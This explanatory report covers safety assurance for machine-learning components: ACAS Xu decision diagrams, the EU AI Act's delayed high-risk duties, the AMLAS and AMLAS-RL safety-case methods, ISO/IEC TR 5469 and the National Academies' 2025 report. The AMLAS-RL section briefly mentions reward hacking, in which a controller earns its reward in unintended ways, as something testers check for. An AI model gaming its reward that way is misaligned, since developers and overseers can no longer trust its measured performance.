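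The ACAS Xu diagrams work the same way, except that each question concerns one binary digit of a grid position. They compress well because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The order of the questions greatly affects the diagram's size, and for one table a better order cut it from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000. Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into ordinary program code and checked it against every entry in the tables.

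The figures below are for one of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues measured the times themselves and took the size of the Safety Net from earlier research.

| | Memory | Average time, desktop | Average time, small onboard computers | Same advisory as the table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | Does not fit | Yes |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 72 to 514 µs | No |
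| Networks with Safety Net | At least 65 MB | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | 0.5 µs | 3 to 7 µs | Yes |

Much of the 944 MB consists of scores that the diagrams leave out. For a fair comparison, Boniol and colleagues put the table at about 94 MB, which is still more than 30 times the size of the diagrams. The difference in speed matters less, because all these times are tiny compared with the one second between advisories. It could matter more in crowded airspace, where the system may need hundreds of evaluations per second.

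Diagrams also make rules easy to check. A program combines the diagram with a rule and looks for any state that breaks the rule, and the answer is exact for every grid point. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten rules from the Reluplex study this way, including some that Katz and colleagues had tested on only one network. Four of the ten failed on at least two of the five tables. For example, one rule forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height, but two tables include such turns. Either the tables contain mistakes or the rules were too simple. A network that matched the tables perfectly would break the same rules, so someone who knows about flying has to decide whether the tables or the rules are the real specification.

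The diagrams' main weakness is that they leave out the scores. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before it chooses an advisory, which is impossible with a diagram that holds only final advisories. ACAS Xu also averages scores over several possible intruder positions to allow for sensor error. Adding scores to the diagrams would make them much larger. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets have the same weakness because they also keep only the advisory.

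For a single intruder, the diagram is the better choice. It is exact, it is smaller than a network with its corrections, and Boniol and colleagues built it for the full tables rather than for a simplified system. A network could still be useful for its scores, or because it varies smoothly between grid points. Julian and colleagues believe this smoothness helped their network avoid some simulated collisions that the table did not. But a developer who relies on the network performing better than the table can no longer use the table to show that the network is correct.

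### Why a pedestrian detector has no such table

All these methods depend on a complete list of right answers, which exists because ACAS Xu has only seven inputs and its designers could calculate the best advisory for each combination. Nobody can make such a list for images, because even a colour picture only 32 pixels square can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. For detecting pedestrians or tumours, the closest substitute is a set of labelled examples, which covers almost none of the images a camera or scanner could produce. A Safety Net for a tumour detector could store corrections only for scans that someone had already diagnosed.

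Formal verification of image networks can therefore only check a weaker rule, that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label. One set of tests in the 2026 competition checks networks that recognise traffic signs, using three photographs for each network. One of these networks identifies 96 per cent of German test signs but only 82 per cent of Chinese ones, and a proof about small changes to three German photographs would not reveal this difference.

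## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the standards that were not ready

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI in every part of the economy. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places few requirements on most others. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems only if they fulfil a list of duties. The maker of a tumour detector, for example, will have to show that it is accurate, robust and trained on suitable data, even though no one can check it against a complete table of right answers.

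The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Two ways to become high-risk

The first way an AI system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that one of those laws covers and that needs a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an outside body checks that the product complies with the law before it is sold.

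A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples from household heating. Software that makes a gas burner more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because a mistake only leaves the house cold or the bill high. The guidelines also list as a safety component an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, which is what the engineers added to the gas plant described earlier.

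The second way depends on the system's purpose. Annex III lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk even if no product law covers it. Most of them, such as hiring and border control, mainly concern people's rights, but one covers critical infrastructure, including safety components used in running road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A company can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that does only a minor task, such as preparing a file for a person to assess, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

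Software that marks suspected tumours on scans is high-risk in the first way because it meets both conditions. EU law treats it as a medical device in its own right, and software that informs a diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher, all of which require an outside assessment. The same reasoning would probably apply to a sepsis alert like the one that spread through US hospitals without review.

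A water company's model that adjusts pumps and valves to control pressure is high-risk in the second way. High pressure can burst a main, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater seep in through cracks. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, counts even an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component. Under the 2026 amendment, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that pump control is too essential to qualify, even though the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as extras that the network can function without.

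The Commission's examples for electricity are less convincing. They exclude models that forecast demand, on the grounds that other equipment handles the core safety functions. They exclude forecasts of imbalances between supply and demand, even though the Commission accepts that an error could affect the stability of the grid. They also exclude a tool that warns the control room of a coming outage, partly because it is one precaution among several and partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. The second reason does not account for warnings that fail to arrive, as happened to FirstEnergy's operators in the 2003 blackout.

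Two of the examples also seem to conflict. A tool that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that finds anomalies for an operator to check is not. A supplier could describe the same software either way.

### The duties and who checks them

The middle column below summarises the Act's main technical duties, and the right-hand column gives illustrations.

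| Duty | What the Act requires | What it could mean for a tumour detector |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Plan for tumours that both the software and the radiologist miss |
| Data governance | Use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Include scans from every brand of scanner that customers use |
| Documentation and logs | Keep records that let an authority check compliance and trace what the system did | Save the test results for each version |
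| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let the radiologist see and reject each mark |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Measure the share of tumours found, including on blurred scans |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | Compare the marks with later diagnoses |

The maker also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and changes. Organisations that use a high-risk system have duties too. A water company, for example, would have to follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the model, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. The maker must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

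The same list applies to surgical robots and to software that sorts job applications. The Act has nothing like safety integrity levels, which require more evidence where failure would be worse. It also requires "appropriate" accuracy without limiting how many tumours a detector may miss. Legislators could hardly have set a figure for every product, so they left the detail to standards.

Who checks compliance depends on how the system became high-risk. For the tumour detector, a notified body, which is an organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products, would check the AI duties as part of the assessment it already carries out under device law. The maker of the water controller would assess its own system, declare that it complies and register it with the national authorities. Nobody outside the company has to examine the controller before it goes into use, although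 it could affect a whole city's drinking water.

National market surveillance authorities can later inspect either system, demand its documents and order it off the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### Why companies wanted the standards first

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies don't have to use these standards, but without them they must work out for themselves what the law's general terms mean and then persuade an assessor that they comply.

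Suppose the maker of the tumour detector trained it on scans from four hospitals in two countries and wants to sell it in all 27 member states. The law requires "sufficiently representative" data. One notified body might accept the four hospitals while another asks for ten, and the maker may not learn which answer it will get until it has paid for the study. A standard could specify which patient groups and scanners to check, and how to document any gaps. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards as a way to turn legal requirements into concrete processes.

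For some products, standards also determine whether the maker needs an outside assessor. EU law lets toymakers assess certain toys themselves if they follow harmonised standards for toy safety. When such a toy has a learned safety component, the amended AI Act preserves this option only if the toymaker also follows AI standards that cover all the technical duties. Without those standards, the toymaker would have to pay a notified body to assess the toy. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing, but these were late too.

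### How the dates slipped

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. The AI Act was still a proposal, and the final text came out in July 2024, so for more than a year the bodies were working towards requirements that could change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline, April 2025. In June the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too.

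The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Talks between the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, stalled in April 2026. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes this to disagreement over the product laws in Annex I. The two sides reached a deal in early May, which set fixed dates that no longer depended on readiness, as A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

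The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

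| | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as the water controller | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I, such as the tumour detector | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The published standard covers how a company organises its work, a subject for which other industries already had standards to build on. It doesn't address the harder problem of deciding whether a detector's data are representative or its error rate is acceptable.

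Even after the postponement, companies have less time to prepare than the original schedule allowed. Under that schedule, the standards were due in April 2025, about 15 months before the Annex III duties applied. With the duties moved to December 2027, CEN and CENELEC would have had to finish the standards by the start of September 2026 to leave the same gap, and by then they had not published any.

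Outside assessors may also be in short supply. The amendment lets some notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check compliance with the AI duties too, before they have full approval under the AI Act. According to its preamble, this permission lasts 18 months, so it runs out in January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin. The bodies must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028, and if authorities process the applications slowly, makers could struggle to find an assessor in time.

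### Machinery, medical devices and aircraft

Annex I has two sections. The AI Act applies directly to products in Section A, alongside each product's own safety law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission has to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes rules under those products' own laws. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

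| Product | Section | How the AI requirements reach the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, lifts, toys, pressure equipment | A | Directly, from August 2028 |
| Machinery | B, previously A | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars, trains | B | Through future rules under their own laws, with no deadline in the AI Act |

A company that makes industrial robots will therefore deal with one law instead of two. Its duties may end up much the same, because the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. Until standards exist for those additions, machinery makers can rely on those CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act.

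Medical devices stay in Section A, but the amendment gives the Commission until August 2027 to identify where a product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Risk management and monitoring after sale are obvious candidates, because device law already requires both. The rules on training data are less likely to be limited, because device law has no detailed equivalent. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well.

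Two smaller changes narrow the first route to high-risk status. An AI system used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment also no longer counts if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Aviation was in Section B from the start. The amendment corrected EU aviation law so that regulators take the AI requirements into account when writing more kinds of aviation rule, and EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI is the first step towards writing those rules. Cars are also in Section B, so a European robotaxi would have to satisfy vehicle law but would not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Member states may let companies test AI in Section B products under real conditions if the company and the authority first agree on a test plan.

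### Systems already on the market

The duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its maker significantly changes the design. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a company sells a single copy of its tumour detector in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the duties.

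For learned components, this creates a bad incentive. A hospital's patients and scanners change, so a detector may need retraining to stay accurate. But if authorities treat retraining as a significant change of design, it would bring the detector under the full set of duties, which the maker could avoid by not retraining the model.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that the same exemption covers infrastructure systems in use before 2 December 2027, but that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Local governments own many European water companies. Whether these companies' older controllers ever have to comply may depend on whether the companies count as public authorities.

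### The dispute over the delay

The EU institutions defend the delay in the amendment's preamble, arguing that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had put the rules' effective start at risk and would have raised costs. This is a good argument, since companies can't plan a study to satisfy a requirement that assessors might interpret in several ways. But the Commission was responsible for some of the lateness. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, and it released only a draft, on 19 May.

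With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready, but the duties will start then even if the standards are late again. The Commission's original plan would have protected companies better against a short delay, although its latest possible dates were the same.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The amendment's text largely supports that description. Apart from some relief for smaller companies, the technical duties for a tumour detector are almost the same as before, and even machinery makers will face similar ones under another law. It is less clear that the duties are excessive, since a careful maker of a medical device would want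 risk management, representative data and monitoring anyway. The complaint is stronger where two laws require separate paperwork for the same work, and the amendment leaves most of that problem for the Commission to solve by August 2027.

Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights object for the opposite reason, arguing that the delay leaves people unprotected from systems that legislators have already judged risky. This objection is serious for hiring software and credit scoring, where no product safety law applies. For safety-critical systems, its strength depends on which other laws already cover them.

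Patients are the best protected in the meantime. The Medical Device Regulation already requires a notified body to examine the tumour detector before sale, and its maker must provide clinical evidence, manage risks and report serious incidents. Until 2028, patients will mainly lack the AI Act's specific rules on data, logs and human oversight. Lifts, toys, pressure equipment and gas appliances also remain subject to their own safety laws.

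From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers components that keep learning in use. It is debatable whether it also covers components that their makers trained and then froze, which are the kind most manufacturers would install.

The water controller has the least protection. EU law requires suppliers to assess risks to drinking water, and other directives require operators of essential services to guard against cyberattacks and prepare for disruption. None of these laws specifically requires evidence that a learned controller works. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, so they may help victims if the controller causes harm. But the rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they compensate people only after damage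 has occurred.

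## AMLAS, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "appropriately" accurate, and until the standards exist, its maker has to choose a figure and defend it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for doing that. The developer starts with a hazard, such as a car hitting someone at a crossing, derives measurable requirements for the model, and then builds a safety case for that one component. Researchers at the University of York outlined an earlier, five-stage process in 2020 and published the AMLAS guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current six stages.

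| Stage | Input | Question | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The system's safety requirements, design and operational domain | What must this component do to keep the system safe? | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | What must the model achieve, and under what conditions? | Measurable targets, and expert reviews or simulations that support them |
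| 3. Data | The model's targets | Are the data good enough to train and test it? | Data requirements, and checks of the data against them |
| 4. Learning | The targets and the development data | Did the team choose and train the model sensibly? | A log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The finished model, and data its developers have not seen | Does it meet its targets on new inputs? | Independent test results, and sometimes proofs |
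| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the real system | Does it still work once installed, and will it continue to? | Integration tests, a log of assumptions and a monitoring plan |

For each stage, AMLAS provides a template for part of the safety case, with a claim, its assumptions and blanks for the evidence. If the evidence doesn't support the claim, the team returns to an earlier stage. The method takes the system's hazard analysis as given, so a developer has to combine it with standards for the whole product, such as UL 4600 for driverless cars.

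### From a crossing to a number

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applies York's earlier process to a self-driving car. It covers requirements, data and training, so the verification and deployment steps below are illustrative.

The hazard is that the car hits someone on a pedestrian crossing, so the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. Its operational domain is British roads in daylight and varying weather. In stage 1, the team works out what the component that finds pedestrians in camera images must do for the car to stop in time. The researchers estimate that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably on a damp road. At that distance, the component must therefore identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it, whether it uses machine learning or conventional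 software.

Stage 2 turns this into targets for the model. The camera takes 30 images a second, and the software that receives the detections ignores a change in a single frame. The researchers therefore allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. The detector must also place each person within 50 cm of their true position, and continue to do so even in rain or with a scratched lens.

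Because the researchers wrote out their reasoning, a reader can check it. They assume that comfortable braking reduces the speed by 20 km/h every second. A car travelling at 60 km/h would then stop in three seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), and cover

3 × 8.3 ≈ 25 metres

which is half their figure. The mistake is on the safe side, since the other 25 metres give the car an extra 1.5 seconds to decide.

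### Data and a model that fell short

Developers using AMLAS check whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 data requirements under these headings. For example, the box that a person draws around each pedestrian in a training image must enclose the whole body but be no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary. If the boxes were too loose, a car would treat empty road as occupied.

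The researchers then checked a public set of videos, filmed in North America and Eastern Europe, against the requirements. The cameras were suitable, but the videos contained no British crossings and no fog. Nobody in them was running, carrying an umbrella or wearing a waterproof jacket, and the researchers found no people with disabilities. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

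A network trained on these videos had the miss rates below. They are averages over several detector settings, some of which allow more false alarms than others.

| Height of pedestrian in the image | In full view | More than three-quarters hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 pixels | 47% | 62% |
| 75 to 100 pixels | 20% | 36% |
| 100 to 200 pixels | 8% | 26% |
| 200 to 400 pixels | 7% | 19% |

The top row matters most, because distant people look small. If the car's camera covers about 50 degrees from side to side, a 1.7-metre-tall adult 50 metres away appears about 47 pixels high, slightly smaller than anyone in the table. The network's overall miss rate of 29 per cent does not show this weakness.

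The table doesn't test the one-in-five requirement directly, because it counts pedestrians in separate images, and the researchers could not yet test sequences of frames. But a detector that misses nearly half of small pedestrians is unlikely to meet the requirement. The team would have to go back to stage 3 and film more people at 50 metres, on British crossings.

### Verification and deployment

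After a retrained detector passes its developers' tests, a separate team tests it on data the developers have never seen, including deliberately hard cases such as a child half hidden behind a parked car in fog. Paterson and colleagues suggest thickening simulated fog step by step until the model fails, then comparing the fog density at which it fails with the thickest fog in the operational domain.

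The team would have good evidence that the detector met the requirement if it missed fewer than one frame in five at 50 metres in every kind of weather on their list. If it fell short only in fog, it would still fail the requirement, however good its average was. The developers could then retrain the detector or remove fog from the operational domain. If they removed fog, the car would need a reliable way to recognise it.

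In stage 6, the team installs the model on the car's computer and repeats the tests there, as EASA asks of aircraft makers. It also records what the safety case assumes, such as the type of camera, and plans how to detect changes. Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody listed at the start. For example, one team applied AMLAS to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, the team found that the software could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and had to revise its hazard analysis.

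### From an error rate to a risk

The limit of one missed frame in five came from a judgement about what the rest of the car could tolerate. Gauerhof and colleagues did not calculate how many pedestrians a car would hit if its detector only just met the limit. Hawkins, one of the creators of AMLAS, acknowledges in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) that the method lacks detailed guidance on how to write such requirements or judge whether they are good enough.

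The semantic gap described earlier is part of the difficulty, and it widens when the people who label training data apply a concept inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time.

The scores machine learning engineers use also don't correspond neatly to hazards. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a car's detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres. Stage 2 replaces these requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that combines misses, false alarms and position errors. The developers must then show that any model that reaches that score also meets the three requirements.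 Keeping three separate targets would be safer, because a good combined score can hide a bad result on one of them.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the acceptable risk and works down to the model. The example is a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a No Entry sign. The aircraft's safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in no more than one taxi operation in 5,000. The system examines 12 images during the approach and confirms a sign if its network finds one in at least six, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of missing the sign is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

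C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.

| Share of images missed | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |
| 47% | 3 in 10 |

The network can therefore miss at most 12.4 per cent of images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. The last two rows apply the same rule to the pedestrian study, using its limit of one frame in five and its result for small pedestrians. A detector that only just met the limit would overlook about one pedestrian in 260. The car would get more chances to detect that pedestrian as it came closer, since 12 images take less than half a second, but it would have less room to brake.

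The weak point is the assumption that errors on different images of the same sign are independent. Suppose a network fails on every image of one sign in ten, perhaps because of low sun, and always recognises the others. It meets the requirement because it misses only 10 per cent of images, but it misses one sign in ten instead of the one in 20,000 expected if errors were independent.

Pai accepts that real video violates the assumption and uses the assumption only to set the targets. To check the targets, a team has to test the system on real sequences of images. By the 3/p rule, showing that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take 15,000 approaches without a miss. Pai also calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to establish the miss rate per image. These would be easier to collect but would not show how often the system misses a sign throughout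 an entire approach.

### A version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples, because it learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to earn a numerical reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method as AMLAS-RL.

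In the version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, stage 3 produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets. The team checks the simulator as it would otherwise check the data, including whether it matches the real world and covers the whole operational domain. Requirements apply to whole journeys, since a move that looks harmless can lead to a crash several steps later. Testers also look for reward hacking, in which the controller earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want.

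The researchers tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Verifiers' tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys simulated | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reaches its goal before its energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
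| Hits the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle met all three requirements in the random tests but failed two when it started near the obstacle. They advised going back to stage 3, so they described deployment but did not carry it out. More random tests would probably have missed the problem, which is a good argument for having a separate team that looks for failures.

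The researchers conclude more than their results support. With 1,000 journeys, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a result of 60.2 per cent doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. For the same reason, 57.6 per cent in 250 journeys is weak evidence of failure. The requirement limits each journey to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the times are averages. Many journeys could exceed the limit even with an average of 16, so the vehicle may have failed that requirement in every set of tests.

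### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

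Following AMLAS does not prevent this. In the hypothetical stop-sign example, the car is meant for British roads but the training images come from Germany. The team deletes images of signs that Britain doesn't use, which satisfies the data requirement as written. But Germans drive on the right, so German signs mostly stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones, and the detector may do worse in Britain. The pedestrian study is a better model because it reports that its own data and network fell short.

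One remedy is to write objections into the safety case. An objection such as "British signs stand on the left" would then stay in the document until someone answered it with a test on British roads. This makes known problems harder to ignore, but it can't help with problems nobody has thought of.

Authors can also state how confident they are in each piece of evidence, and why. AMLAS allows these confidence arguments but leaves them out of its main templates to keep the templates readable. Some researchers want to calculate confidence as a number, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. A plain statement that the fog images are simulated is probably more useful to a reviewer than a claim of 97 per cent confidence.

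Independent review is the most convincing reply, because outsiders find mistakes. Pai corrected an earlier published analysis of the same aircraft warning system. That analysis allowed the network to miss up to 19 per cent of images and required it to find the sign in five of the 12. By Pai's formula, a system that only just met those requirements would miss signs about twice as often as the safety analysis allows.

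The AMLAS-RL paper also mistakenly swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle in its formula for mathematically checking the vehicle. As printed, the formula requires a crash in at least 60 per cent of journeys, though the results suggest that the researchers checked the right property.

AMLAS requires the verification team to work independently of the developers, but both may have the same employer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties examine safety cases and check whether the evidence is authentic. It also argues that traditional safety cases fit generative AI badly, because developers discover many of its abilities only after training. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional neural networks, not for language models.

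Critics also object, correctly, that safety cases depend on judgement, so two competent reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same one. Assigning a safety integrity level or choosing a pass mark takes judgement too, but a safety case at least shows a reviewer where the judgements are.

The objection that there is little evidence safety cases work is harder to answer. Britain began requiring them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Safety later improved, but the regulator and working practices changed too, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed.

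There is even less evidence for AMLAS. Teams have applied it to a wildfire alert, to emergency braking for pedestrians and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues say these studies give some evidence that the method can be applied, and they are still evaluating how well it works. None of the studies they describe compares accidents with and without AMLAS, and serious accidents are so rare that such a comparison could take many years. It would be quicker to plant errors in safety cases and count how many of the errors reviewers find with and without the AMLAS templates.

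### How ISO/IEC classifies AI in safety functions

Makers of industrial equipment also have to satisfy assessors who work from functional safety standards. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 helps them decide how far those standards apply to AI. It combines the three technology classes with the six usage levels below. The right-hand column gives examples.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for a car |
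|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automated decisions | Detects a pedestrian and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automated decisions | Diagnoses a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Generates code for automatic braking |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | Helps to write a diagnostic program |
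| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Slows the car near schools, so emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | Chooses the music |

The technology class matters at every level except D. The technical report says deep learning models probably belong in class II or III, even if the ordinary code that runs them is class I.

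The pedestrian detector is at level A1, so its maker has to show that it belongs in class II, because according to the technical report, no adequate methods are known for class III. To do this, the maker would identify the properties the detector needs, choose methods for achieving them, set acceptance criteria and justify all of this in an overall argument. AMLAS could supply much of that argument.

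The choice of level can also be disputed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* puts its leak-forecasting model at level D, because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. But the model is meant to let operators act before a shutdown is needed, and one of ISO/IEC's examples of level C is changing how often a safety system has to act. An assessor who chose level C would want more evidence for the same software.

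TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, would set requirements in its first part, give guidance in its second, and provide worked examples in its third. The scope given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI that helps develop safety functions. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the document.

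The published scope covers requirements on processes, methods and architectures, but it doesn't specify how low a model's error rate would have to be. Comments on the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft like this normally has to pass another ballot before publication.

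## The National Academies' 2025 call for new assurance practices

AMLAS can help a developer argue that a learned component is safe, but a US robotaxi company or water utility can use one without showing that argument to any federal regulator. In the 2025 report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a National Academies committee argued that makers should show that systems with learned components are safe before they come into wide use. Much of the account of machine learning's difficulties at the start of this reference report comes from the committee's report.

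Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risks, paid for the study. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the 11-member committee. Most members were university researchers, while one came from IBM and one from Microsoft. None worked for a regulator or a company that makes cars, aircraft or medical devices, although the committee consulted industry and safety professionals.

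The National Academies asked the committee how to test systems that contain machine learning, what kinds of assurance are possible and what research would help. The committee was allowed to make findings but not recommendations, which may be why its proposals give little detail and don't specify an agency, law or budget. It also left out security and the role of human operators, so it says little about the automation bias that worries the FDA. Its evidence runs only to the end of 2024.

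### Why guidance is not enough

The committee finds that governments have made progress on guidance for machine learning, but that guidance alone is not enough for safety-critical systems. For example, NIST's general AI risk framework may not be sufficient when a learned component performs a safety function.

To show the size of the problem, the National Academies compare the best image classifier they cite, which labels 97 per cent of photographs correctly, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is loose, because classifier errors are measured per photograph and dangerous failures usually per hour, and because many safety functions need only SIL 1 or SIL 2. But the gap is still large after any reasonable correction for these differences.

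The committee does not expect better learning methods to close the gap. Engineers would instead add other sensors, such as radar, or have the component flag uncertain outputs. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 1,000 objects wrong and marks 100 as uncertain, including 29 of the 30 errors. If the car slows down for those 100, it acts on one error in the other 900. That error rate is 27 times lower, but still about a million times higher than one in a billion. Even with uncertainty estimates this good, the rest of the system would have to provide most of the reduction in errors.

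### Evidence before broad use

The National Academies' central proposal is to require makers to show that a system is "sufficiently safe" before it goes into broad use, rather than rely on investigations after accidents. The FAA already works with aircraft makers from early in the design process, whereas NHTSA usually gets involved near the end. The proposal would therefore change much more for US cars than for aircraft.

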